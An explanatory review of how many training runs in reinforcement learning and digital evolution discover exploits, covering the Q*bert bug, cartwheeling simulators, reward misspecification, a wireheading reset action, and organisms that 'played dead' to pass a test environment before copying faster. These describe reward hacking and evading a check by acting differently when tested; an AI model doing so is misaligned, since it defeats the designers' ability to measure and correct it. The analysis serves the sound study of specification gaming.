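After one hour of training, none of the three canonical runs had found the bug. Each policy scored the same in all 30 of its test games, and none scored more than 8,000. One run therefore found the bug between the one-hour and five-hour measurements, and a team that could train for only one hour would have published three unremarkable Q\*bert scores. More training didn't help every run, since the lowest mean after five hours, 5,137, is below all three one-hour means. At least one policy therefore got worse on average.

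The reimplemented OpenAI strategy did not find the bug in any of its three runs. This is almost no evidence about whether it is less likely to find the bug than the canonical strategy, even though its weights give a freak game less influence. If both methods were equally likely to find the bug and exactly one of the six runs did, that run would be a canonical one half the time.

The policy with the bug isn't clearly the better player by ordinary benchmark standards. The best OpenAI run scored 12,775 in every test game, so it probably beat the policy with the bug in most of the 30, though the OpenAI run's mean is only a twentieth as high.

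The 8 in 30 is also a narrow measurement. A trained policy always takes its highest-rated action, and the many results with no spread suggest that the idle actions at the start were the only chance element in the test games. If so, one policy can play only about 30 different games, one for each length of delay, and the preprint's count means that roughly a quarter of those delays lead the policy into the bug. More test games would mostly repeat the same 30. The effect of the delay also fits what players found on real consoles, where a short pause decides whether the glitch appears.

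The published version leaves out the 22-of-30 remark, but its readers can still work out the episode frequency from the averages, as above.

There is a further reason to be careful with one in three. People discuss the Q\*bert bug because at least one run found it. Had all three missed it, the paper would have had no bug to report, and nobody would now be asking about its frequency. If the true run frequency is $p$, the average share among sets of three runs that contain at least one discovery is

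$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^3}$$

For a bug that 10% of runs find, this comes to 37%. A true frequency of one in ten would therefore typically appear in the literature as one in three, even if every team honestly reported all of its runs.

### The other 15 runs

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried averaging the best 10 to 400 copies, comparing six numbers over 18 Q\*bert runs in all, before settling on 50. They plot the average score of every run but print figures only for the three runs with 50, and they don't mention how many copies were averaged in the run that found the bug. If the plot and the printed results share those three runs, the printed results alone are compatible with anything from 1 to 16 of the 18 runs finding the bug.

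The mean test scores of all 18 runs would have settled how often evolution strategies found the bug. If the bug appears in just one of a run's 30 test games, it adds about 33,000 points to the run's mean, which is twice the score of the best canonical run without it, so any such run would stand out. The number of these runs would combine results from six settings, but it would show whether the discovery with the setting of 50 was a fluke.

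For other games, the paper indicates how common a strategy was. In Seaquest, most runs converged on diving to the sea floor and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. In Enduro, most learned to keep the car in the middle of the road and accelerate. In Breakout, the canonical evolution strategy found reasonable solutions in only "a few settings". For Q\*bert, the paper reports only that the method "found" two interesting solutions.

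### Variation between runs

Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the high variance of individual runs among their findings, and observe that runs with the same settings but different starting parameters often end with very different scores. In the conclusion of the published version, they distinguish this variance from the variance between test games of one trained policy. This is the distinction between run frequency and episode frequency, applied to scores rather than to the bug.

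They suggest training several policies side by side and giving more computing time to the promising ones. This would reduce the variance but make exploits more common. If one run in three finds the bug, a system that trains three policies and keeps the best ends up with the bug whenever any of the three finds it. The chance of that is $1-(2/3)^3$, or about 70%.

Fuks, Awad, Hutter and colleagues later trained the same canonical strategy again in *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*, with the best 50 copies and 400 processors for ten hours. They made five runs per game instead of three and reported every run's mean and spread. But they used nine games, adding BankHeist and Phoenix and leaving out Q\*bert. If they had also run Q\*bert five times and never found the bug, the combined tally would have been 1 of 8, and the upper end of the interval would have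 fallen from 91% to about 53%.

In their tables, the canonical strategy's scores vary widely between runs even on games with no reported exploit. After ten hours, the five runs averaged between 1,372 and 6,373 points on Alien and between 25 and 122 on Enduro. So a wide gap between runs isn't by itself a sign that one of them found a bug. The Q\*bert result stands out because it was nearly 16 times the next best run's and because scores varied hugely between games played by the same policy.

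The new method in that paper also affects when a run can find an exploit. It starts with games half as long as a game of random play and repeatedly doubles the limit, so that an agent learns simple things before it has to survive for long. In Space Invaders, agents trained this way for two hours had never seen the mothership, which appears later in the game and is worth many points, and they scored less on average than agents trained on full games. The Q\*bert bug also comes late, since the agent must complete a round first. Short games would probably delay its discovery, and a run that stopped early might never reach it.

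Fuks and colleagues caution that the original OpenAI results came from a single run per game. On Q\*bert that run scored 147.5, while the three one-hour runs of the Freiburg reimplementation scored from 1,250 to 8,275. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how the two teams limited game length.

### Can a high score reveal the bug?

An agent that scores very highly on Q\*bert might be using the blinking platforms, jumping off the pyramid with Coily, or just playing well. You can't tell which from an average score. The arithmetic above worked only because Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported the spread for each run and had already watched the policy play.

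High Atari scores are hard to interpret for other reasons too. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes an error in the standard emulator that affects Asterix. When the score reaches a million, the emulator sends a reward of minus one million, which resets the total to zero. An almost perfect agent therefore finished with a score that looked like random play, and a weaker agent could appear to beat it. The same error occurred in Video Pinball and Defender, and the paper recommends watching for very large negative rewards to find it in other games.

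A similarly easy check would work for Q\*bert. Both bugs let the score grow while the agent stays on the same pyramid, so logging the number of completed rounds alongside the score would expose them in every test game of every run.

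## Which other reinforcement learning studies counted the runs with an unexpected strategy?

Few reinforcement learning studies outside hide-and-seek and Q\*bert trained many runs and counted those that used an unexpected strategy. The clearest count comes from an ice hockey video game, where 20 runs differed only in their seed, and 9 learned one way of scoring while 11 learned another. Earlier studies of simulated walking and running trained dozens of runs and described strange ways of moving, but did not report how many runs learned each one.

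### Odd gaits among 100 seeds

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained simulated bodies to move forwards in MuJoCo, the simulator OpenAI also used for hide-and-seek. They ran 100 seeds on each of six tasks, with fixed settings for each task, so the runs were true replicates.

Mania and colleagues' method is close to an evolution strategy, but it trains quickly because its policy is a single matrix that multiplies the agent's observations, with no neural network. On one machine with 48 processors, half of the seeds reached an average reward of 6,000 with a simulated humanoid within 21 minutes. A popular deep reinforcement learning method took about a day. Mania and colleagues write that they could run 100 seeds only because their method needs so little computation.

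Mania and colleagues found that the humanoid learned different gaits with different seeds, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirl. These gaits don't depend on a bug, because the reward doesn't specify how the body should move. The paper says of these gaits that its experiment "better emphasizes their prevalence", but it doesn't report how many seeds produced each one. That passage also doesn't explain how the researchers told the gaits apart. They presumably watched the policies move, since a reward curve doesn't distinguish a hop from a walk.

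The published curves show percentiles of reward, so readers can't use them to work out the number of runs with an unexpected strategy. About 70 of the 100 seeds succeeded on the humanoid. The other 30 or so include seeds that needed more training as well as seeds stuck in a poor gait, and some successful seeds may also have learned an odd gait.

With 100 seeds, a count would have been informative. If 10 of the 100 runs had learned to hop on one leg, the 95% interval for the run frequency would be about 5% to 18%, far narrower than any interval from three runs. A gait that 3% of runs learn would also appear at least once in about 95% of experiments with 100 seeds.

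The odd gaits appeared on seeds that trained slowly, so a team that reported only its best runs would leave them out. It would still include the Q\*bert bug, because that bug produced the highest score.

The standard humanoid reward also encouraged standing still, because it includes 5 points for every step on which the body hasn't fallen. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps collects nearly 5,000 points. Mania and colleagues found that their method learned to do this. They removed the bonus during training and required 6,000 points for success. An earlier paper had used a threshold of 2,500, which a motionless humanoid passes. A score threshold therefore counts the runs that found a given strategy only if other strategies can't reach it.

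### Runs that differed in more than the seed

*On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) reports a strategy that broke the MuJoCo simulator, but the runs were not replicates. The algorithm learns a model of how the simulated body responds to its actions and uses the model to plan ahead. One task was HalfCheetah, a two-legged body that earns reward for running fast. Some of the agents with tuned hyperparameters learned to cartwheel.

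Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in a blog post about the work, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, that a stumble can turn into a successful cartwheel. A chain of cartwheels builds up much more speed than running. Some agents went so fast that the simulator's numbers overflowed, and MuJoCo logged a warning that the simulation was unstable.

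Zhang and colleagues don't state how many runs cartwheeled. Their evidence for the strategy is a video, very high scores and the overflow errors. However, they stopped plotting a search's curve once a third of its agents had crashed with the error. Population-based training, the method that reached the highest scores in the main HalfCheetah searches, used 40 agents per search, so a curve that ends for this reason means at least 14 had crashed. This count leaves out any agent that cartwheeled too slowly to break the simulator.

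Even 14 crashes would not be 14 independent discoveries. The agents had different hyperparameters, and population-based training also copies successful agents. Every five episodes, copies of agents from the top eight of the 40 replace the bottom eight. If one cartwheeling agent entered the top eight and its copies kept the gait, the group would double each round on average. It would reach 16 agents after four rounds, or 20 of the 300 training episodes, so a single discovery could account for every crash.

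Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that replaced poor performers with better agents saved earlier in training. When they used it to tune the planning settings, the agents reliably learned to run fast but didn't learn the cartwheeling exploit. A cheetah has to fall over before it can learn to roll, and the variant kept replacing the ones that fell.

Zhang and colleagues took the best settings from each search, trained the algorithm again with five seeds, and plotted the average score, with a marker where the overflow began. They don't say how many of the five seeds cartwheeled. On HalfCheetah, the settings from population-based training did worse in these runs than the settings from simpler searches, although its best agents had scored around 50,000 during the search. They suggest that the agents' different starting points may explain this. The result would also make sense if cartwheeling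 depended on an early accident as well as on the settings.

Most agents in the searches that rarely produced cartwheels finished near 10,000, so a score threshold could have separated many of the cartwheelers from the runners. Zhang and colleagues plot histograms of final scores, which come close to a count of cartwheelers. But each histogram covers many different settings, so it would give the share of settings that led to cartwheels, not how often runs with the same settings did.

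Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more. They varied the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations. They trained the agents on a proxy reward and then measured the true reward, which represented what a designer would want.

In one traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge from a ramp onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic there. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer slowed down, but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour at some level of capability a phase transition,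 and found one for four of their nine proxy rewards.

They also counted problematic policies. One author labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of other policies, and the team left out ambiguous cases. For the speed proxy, 7 of 23 policies were problematic. For the other four benchmark tasks, three on traffic and one on responses to COVID, the counts were 7 of 10, 9 of 16, 9 of 12 and 6 of 13. These counts don't show how often repeated runs of the same setup produce a problematic policy, because the policies differ in network size.

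Pan and colleagues don't say how many seeds they trained at each network size, which affects how to interpret a phase transition. If all seven problematic policies were the seven largest networks, luck would be a very poor explanation, since randomly assigning the labels would produce that pattern about once in 245,000 tries. But if they trained one run per size, a sharp drop in the plot could also come from a gradual change in the share of runs that find the exploit. For example, if 20% of runs found it at one size and 60% at the next, a single run at each size could make the change look sudden.

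They don't report how many runs found the exploit that most resembles the Q\*bert bug. In the Atari game Riverraid, they rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. They write that "some of the agents" used a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. In this game they didn't find that larger networks exploited the reward more, so the seed may have had more influence than capability. Training several runs at one network size would have tested that.

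They also tried to detect problematic policies automatically. Their detectors flagged policies that chose actions at very different rates from a trusted policy in the same situations. The best scores were near 90%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. This general measure of unusual behaviour was therefore too unreliable to replace a definition of the specific exploit.

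### Counts by seed in a hockey game and a grid world

Electronic Arts used reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie of a development version of its hockey game NHL 26. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained a forward to score against the goalie with the same controls a human player has. They repeated the ordinary training 20 times, changing only the seed. Nine runs learned a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and eleven learned a backhand shot from the right.

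The team classified each run by letting the trained agent score 100 goals, then recording its most common type of shot and the average position of those shots. This makes the count easy to check, but it can miss some behaviour. One agent in a later experiment shot from two different places depending on where it started, so about a third of its shots were more than two metres from the average position. The agents also learned to score without shooting, and the first version of the recording code didn't register those goals.

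Fuchs and colleagues don't disclose which strategies the developers consider exploits, because they don't want to help players abuse them. The 9 and 11 are therefore counts of unexpected strategies, and either or both may be legitimate ways to score. They are still the closest match to a run frequency in any of these studies. For the snapshot, 9 of 20 gives an interval of about 23% to 68%. If the true frequency were 45%, three runs would all learn the same shot about 26% of the time, and a team that did only three might then conclude that there was only one good strategy.

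The 20 runs also missed some available strategies. Fuchs and colleagues designed a method that trains agents one after another and gives no reward for a goal scored with the same type of shot as an earlier agent's goal and from within two metres of it. Two searches with this method found both of the original strategies and eight more that none of the 20 ordinary runs had ended with. For each of those eight, the interval for the share of ordinary runs that would end with it therefore extends up to about 17%. When the team showed its first results to the game's developers, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

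Each of the two searches also found a strategy that the other missed. Fuchs and colleagues warn that a fix may have failed even if a new search doesn't find the exploit. The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how often runs learn the exploit. If 45% of runs learn it, five runs would all miss it about 5% of the time even if the developer had changed nothing. If only 10% learn it, five runs would all miss it about 59% of the time. Fuchs and colleagues therefore recommend that testers try the old exploit by hand.

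Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, also counted outcomes by seed, but he added the possible exploit himself. His agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They also had three internal needs that grew over time, for new views, picking up objects and opening doors. An agent received extra reward when it reduced its drive, the sum of the squares of the three needs. In some runs, the agents had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it is a simple form of wireheading, in which an agent gets reward by tampering with its own reward signal.

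The extra reward at each step equals the fall in drive, so the total over an episode is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Every need starts at 0.5, so this total can't exceed $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$, however often the agent resets the needs. Metoyer calculated that solving the task while resetting the needs once or twice gives more reward than this on all 200 layouts he checked. An agent that maximised its reward would therefore still solve the task.

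In practice, the reset action almost always prevented the agents from learning it. Metoyer used 20 seeds for each of four settings, which varied how quickly the needs grew and whether the algorithm rescaled its estimates of how good each action was.

| Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved with the reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
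| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer also reports the totals, 2 of 80 against 71 of 80. The separate rows are more informative because the 80 runs are not replicates. In the third row, nine of 20 runs failed even without the reset action, so the reset action can't be responsible for every failure in that row.

An agent that fails the task has not necessarily learned to tamper. Metoyer reports that the policies with the reset action stayed close to random. He labels an agent a "tamperer" if it resets its needs at least once per episode and a "tamper-looper" if it does so more than five times. A policy that picked randomly among its seven actions would reset its needs about 91 times in a full episode of 640 steps, so it would be labelled a tamper-looper without having learned anything. The thresholds make the classification repeatable, but counting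 exploits would also require comparing the agents with random behaviour.

Another strength of the experiment is that, from the third round onwards, Metoyer fixed the predictions, tests and scoring scripts before training, although his own statement is the only evidence of the timing. He also found that deducting 0.1 points for each reset made the agent return to the intended task in every seed. Because he built the reset action into the environment, the results don't show how often agents discover unintended loopholes.

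### Robots and very short runs

Three arXiv searches for studies from 2025 and 2026, one aimed at robots, found no robotics study that counted how many training seeds produced an exploit. The searches didn't cover news sites or company reports, so such a count may exist elsewhere.

Robotics papers count related things, such as simulation errors. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) uses software to monitor test episodes for errors in how simulated objects touch each other. It examines policies that other teams had already trained, so its rates are shares of test episodes, not of training runs. In one of the benchmarks, "seed" refers to the random set-up of a test scene rather than to a training run.

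*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compares training seeds on a physical humanoid robot with modified feet and extra batteries. With a standard method that randomises the simulator during training, the policies from all three seeds collapsed. This count of failures doesn't show how many policies relied on a flaw in the simulator, since a robot can also fall because the extra weight is too much for it.

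A lack of exploits can also mean that the agents were too weak to find any. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests ways to prevent reward hacking in a small grid world, mostly with one seed per experiment. Its pilot runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the study it extends. The paper acknowledges that the agents may have failed to hack the reward partly because they had barely learned to do anything.

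## Do the stories from digital evolution say how often an exploit evolved?

The best-known stories from digital evolution almost never include the number of runs, so they show that an exploit can evolve but not how often it does. Digital evolution is evolution inside a computer, and it includes the evolution strategies that played Atari games. Often the researcher defines success with a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate program, simulated creature or robot controller. In other experiments, self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time without such a formula.

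*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprising results, chosen from 90 submitted after a call on the field's mailing lists. The paper gives three reasons why such results seldom appear in ordinary papers. Many scientists think surprise is too subjective to report. The surprising behaviour often had nothing to do with the research question or got in its way. Papers also conventionally describe the final, successful experiments as if there had been no others. This convention matters most for counting exploits, because they usually appear in earlier runs, before researchers fix the flaw that allowed them.

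None of the 32 accounts gives a total number of runs or populations. Two indicate how many runs or populations showed the behaviour, but neither is about an exploit. In one, simulated organisms that followed a trail of food evolved a step counter "in one run of evolution". In the other, a complex logical function evolved in about half of the replicate populations, which start from the same ancestor under the same conditions. Where the other accounts indicate frequency at all, they use only words such as "occasionally" and "consistently". The account of Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs, comes closest to giving a count. Parasites and other complex relationships evolved the first time Tierra ran without crashing. One success in one run is compatible with any run frequency above 2.5%.

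Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. Their collection is good evidence that many researchers have been surprised. It is much weaker evidence of how often a run produces a surprise, because they asked for surprises, and a researcher whose runs all behaved as expected had nothing to send. They suggest surveying how often researchers are surprised, but this would also count researchers rather than runs.

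The Q\*bert bug is one of the 32 stories, and in this case the original paper does report how many runs found it. Only one of the three main runs did. The collection leaves this out and describes how "the agent" raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. Two of the original paper's three authors also co-wrote the collection, so the count is probably missing because nobody thought the story needed it.

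### Falling over, crashing opponents and playing dead

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies of connected blocks and small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to crawl or walk, and scored them by their average speed over the ground during a ten-second life. They evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. If a tower's centre of mass starts at height $h$, it moves roughly $h$ sideways as the tower topples, which gives an average speed of about $h/10$ per second. A taller creature therefore scores higher without any coordinated movement. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

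Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it also "occasionally" produced a tall tower that stood still. That could mean that towers evolved in a few runs, or that a few creatures in many runs were towers. He then scored creatures by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some became long poles with a heavy head. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air and gave a score nearly ten times better without a jump.

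The noughts-and-crosses exploit comes from a 1997 class on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. Students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on a board without edges. One entry was a neural network evolved to choose moves. It used an exponential output function, which turns an input of 20 into about 485 million, so that it could choose squares over a wide range. Networks that immediately played an extremely distant square won many games, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed. How often this evolves depends on the opponents as well as on chance, since the move gives no advantage against a program that stores only the occupied squares.

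Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with harmful mutations, and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to detect these inputs and stop copying, so they "played dead" during the test, passed it, and copied faster outside it.

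Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performs such a task half the time has an even chance of passing the test and can still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria prevented this by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors had. The collection doesn't report how many populations he evolved or in how many of them either trick appeared.

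Antoine Cully's team worked on a six-legged robot that could adapt to damage. They used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides gaits into cells by how much of the time each foot touches the ground and keeps the fastest gait in each cell. They expected the cell for gaits in which no foot touches the ground to stay empty, but in simulation a robot filled it by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

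Lehman and colleagues classify elbow-walking as a legitimate solution, not an exploit. The robot still met its objective in an unintended way. One run of MAP-Elites produces a whole map of gaits, so the run frequency would be the share of maps in which this cell is filled. An ordinary search for the fastest gait could discard elbow-walking as too slow, whereas MAP-Elites keeps a slow gait if its cell has nothing better. The run frequency could therefore differ greatly between the two methods, even with the same robot and simulator.

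### The aircraft brake

In 1997, Robert Feldt used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, to control a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. A simulator penalised each program for stopping the plane too late and for putting too much force on the cable, the plane or the pilot. According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately. They created a force so large that its value overflowed, and the simulator sometimes treated it as zero.

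Feldt's report *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002) gives a slightly different account of the exploit, in which the programs returned "not-a-number", a special value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The report is also part of his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), which the collection cites.

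Both versions may describe the same fault. In standard floating-point arithmetic, a number that is too large becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives not-a-number. Checking whether not-a-number is above a limit always returns false, so a simulator that only checked for excessive forces wouldn't detect any.

Feldt writes that all the programs in the population soon used the exploit. This is the share of programs within a population, not the share of runs that found the exploit. A single discovery can spread by copying, as with the cartwheeling agents in population-based training.

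We can estimate how quickly this happens from the settings in Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*. Each run kept 1,000 programs for 200 generations, and chose parents by tournaments of five, in which the best of five randomly picked programs wins. If one program has an unbeatable score, the share of programs without the exploit after $n$ generations is about

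$$0.999^{5^n}$$

If mutation and recombination break no copies of the exploit, about 88% of the population still lacks it after three generations and about 4% after five. In a run that finds the exploit, almost the whole population would therefore use it within a few generations, even if only one run in a hundred finds it.

Counting high scores can also overstate how often an exploit evolved. In a project on automatic software repair, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that program and to many others that hadn't done anything unusual.

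Feldt fixed the simulator, checked it for similar faults and restarted the experiment. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) reports the results of 80 runs, five for each of 16 settings. For each run, it gives how many of 10,000 test landings the best program failed, which ranged from 392 to 3,609. It warns that the test environment must be free from errors, but does not mention the exploit or the number of runs before the restart. The later experiment in Feldt's 1999 paper increased the total to 400 runs, 25 for each setting.

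The 80 published runs used the repaired simulator, so they can't show how often the exploit evolved before the repair. They do suggest that the repair worked. Even the best program failed 392 landings, so no program had a trick that gave a perfect result for every aircraft.

Feldt's 2002 report quotes another researcher, Peter Bentley, on loopholes of this kind: "The bugs are never reported in any publication". Feldt's own 1998 paper is an example. It counts the failures of every published program, but a reader would not know that an earlier version of the experiment had gone wrong.

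### The circuit that became a radio

The evolved radio is not in the collection, but its original paper gives the number of runs. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an experiment in which Paul Layzell evolved real electronic circuits. A computer connected ten transistors through programmable switches, measured each resulting circuit and bred new circuits from the best ones. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times per second. Oscillators normally use a capacitor for timing, but he wanted one that worked without it.

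A random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation gave the search nowhere to start. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the fitness function was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency, and $k$ is a constant. The fraction $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ is the lowest of 20 frequency measurements divided by the highest, so it rewards a steady signal. The 20 measurements together took about two milliseconds.

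Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency changed rapidly. These circuits seem to have amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory instead of generating their own. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

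Bird and Layzell don't specify how many circuits "some" refers to. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, so at most ten could have ended with a radio. If "some" means at least two, the count is between 2 and 10, and the chance that a run evolves a radio could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%. An exact count would have narrowed this range; 5 of 20, for example, would give about 9% to 49%.

Some of the ten successful runs may also have produced circuits that depended on something unintended, so they can't all be counted as runs without an exploit. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In one typical circuit, the frequency changed by up to 30% when the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while he had an oscilloscope connected to them.

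How often a radio evolves also depends on the room. The same 20 runs could not have picked up these signals in a laboratory that had no computers nearby or that blocked radio signals. So if another team repeated the experiment elsewhere and found no radios, that would not show that the original result was a fluke.

### The counts side by side

This table covers, for each case, the last phase in which the exploit was possible. For the aircraft brake, that phase was the runs before the repair.

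| Case | Runs made | Runs that found it | What is known about the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling creatures | Not stated in the collection | Not stated in the collection | Not stated in the collection |
| Tall jumping creatures | Not stated in the collection | "Occasionally" for still towers | Small creatures that jumped about 7 cm |
| Noughts-and-crosses player | Not stated in the collection | Not stated in the collection | Not stated in the collection |
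| Organisms that played dead | Not stated in the collection | Not stated in the collection | Not stated in the collection |
| Elbow-walking robot | Not stated in the collection | Not stated in the collection | Not stated in the collection |
| Aircraft brake | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Evolved radio | 20 | "Some", at most 10 | 10 runs produced oscillators |
| Q\*bert bug | 3 in the original paper | 1, inferred from the scores | Average scores for both runs |

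Counts not stated in the collection may still exist elsewhere. Sims, Krcah, Cully and Ofria all published papers on related work, which may include them. A count for the tournament is less likely to be found, because the collection cites papers on the neural network method but none on the contest itself.

### Easy exploits and rare ones

If almost every run finds an exploit, the missing count matters little. The first run will reveal the problem, and the designer has to change the fitness function whether 90% or 100% of runs find it. The count matters more if only a few runs find the exploit, because a team can easily miss it.

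A collection of stories will contain both exploits that most runs find and exploits that few runs find. Suppose there are ten exploits that 2% of runs find for every one that 90% of runs find, and a team makes five runs in each case. The team would almost certainly see the common exploit and would have about a 10% chance of seeing each rare one, so about half of its stories would be about rare exploits. Without counts of how many runs found each exploit, a reader could not tell which stories those were.

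The time of discovery can help. Suppose the brake exploit appeared in the fifth of 200 generations, which would fit "almost immediately", and that Feldt had made only one run. If the chance of discovery is the same in every generation, a run finds the exploit within the first fraction $f$ of its training budget with probability

$$1-(1-p)^f$$

where $p$ is the run frequency for the whole budget. With $f = 5/200$, this probability is below 5% unless $p$ is above about 87%. One very early discovery is therefore good evidence that most runs would find the exploit eventually. A discovery halfway through the budget gives a lower limit of only about 10%.

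Even this estimate depends on the number of runs. If the story describes the earliest discovery among ten runs, the limit of 87% falls to about 19%. To use an early discovery as evidence, a reader needs to know that the researcher did not pick the fastest run.

How an exploit works is another clue to how often it evolves. Sims's creatures could improve their score gradually by growing taller, so many different starting bodies could lead to a falling tower. The organisms that played dead had a harder task because they needed to respond differently to the test inputs than to ordinary ones. Their copying speeds also stayed level for a while before rising, so a shorter experiment would have missed the trick. The falling towers were therefore probably the easier exploit to evolve, but confirming this would require a count of the runs that found each exploit.

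Researchers can also test how much of the search space leads to a behaviour. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light and expected them to steer smoothly, but many spun their way to it. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible controllers produces spinning, while smooth steering needs a delicate balance. Researchers could check an exploit similarly by generating random programs or creatures and counting those that already show it. If one in a thousand does, a starting population of 1,000 will contain at least one about 63% of the time.

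When some runs find a behaviour and others don't, restarting evolution from the same point shows whether later chance events caused the difference. One group evolved populations whose members produced a substance that helped their neighbours, then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations quickly lost the genes for the substance, but some consistently kept them when the researchers repeated this second stage many times from the same population. In the populations that kept them, these genes often overlapped essential ones, so most mutations that stopped production also did serious damage.

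The outcome therefore depended largely on what had evolved before the cost went up. Whether an exploit evolves could likewise depend on a run's early history. If so, restarting repeatedly from one saved population would make the exploit look almost certain or almost impossible, even if half of all independent runs would find it.

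## What do replicate populations show about rare innovations?

A new ability can evolve in some replicate populations and not in others. A complex logic function evolved in 23 of 50 populations of computer programs, the ability to grow on citrate in 1 of 12 populations of bacteria, and a new way of infecting cells in 24 of 96 cultures of a virus. The share that succeeds depends strongly on what the environment rewards and on what each population evolved earlier.

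Each of these abilities took an unlikely series of changes, like an exploit that only some training runs find. They are not exploits in the strict sense, because they did not evade an objective that anyone had written.

### A logic function in 50 populations

The collection of stories from digital evolution mentions a complex logic function that evolved in about half of the replicate populations. This fits an experiment by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, which gives the exact count. (The collection's other frequency, a step counter that evolved "in one run", matches a result by Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*. Their abstract mentions one population that learned to count steps, without a total.)

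Lenski and colleagues used Avida, software that simulates self-copying programs, called digital organisms, on a grid that holds up to 3,600 of them. Each organism is a loop of instructions from a set of 26. It runs them in order, and some of them make it copy itself, one instruction at a time. Copying errors can change, delete or insert an instruction, and the ancestor makes an average of 0.225 errors per copy. Each offspring takes over a cell on the grid and kills any organism already there, so organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

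Organisms need energy to execute instructions. If an organism reads in strings of 32 binary digits and outputs the correct result of a logic function, its energy supply rises by a fixed factor. The factor is 2 for the two simplest functions and 32 for the hardest, EQU (short for "equals"). EQU compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever their digits agree and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. An organism gets the reward only if all 32 digits are right, and only once in its life. Only one of the 26 instructions performs a logic operation, and an organism has to use it at least five times to compute EQU. The shortest program the researchers wrote for EQU had 19 instructions.

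Every population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform logic operations. Each population then evolved for 100,000 units of time, enough for about 15,900 generations of the ancestor. Populations in the same environment differed only in their random seed.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine functions | 50 | 23 |
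| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

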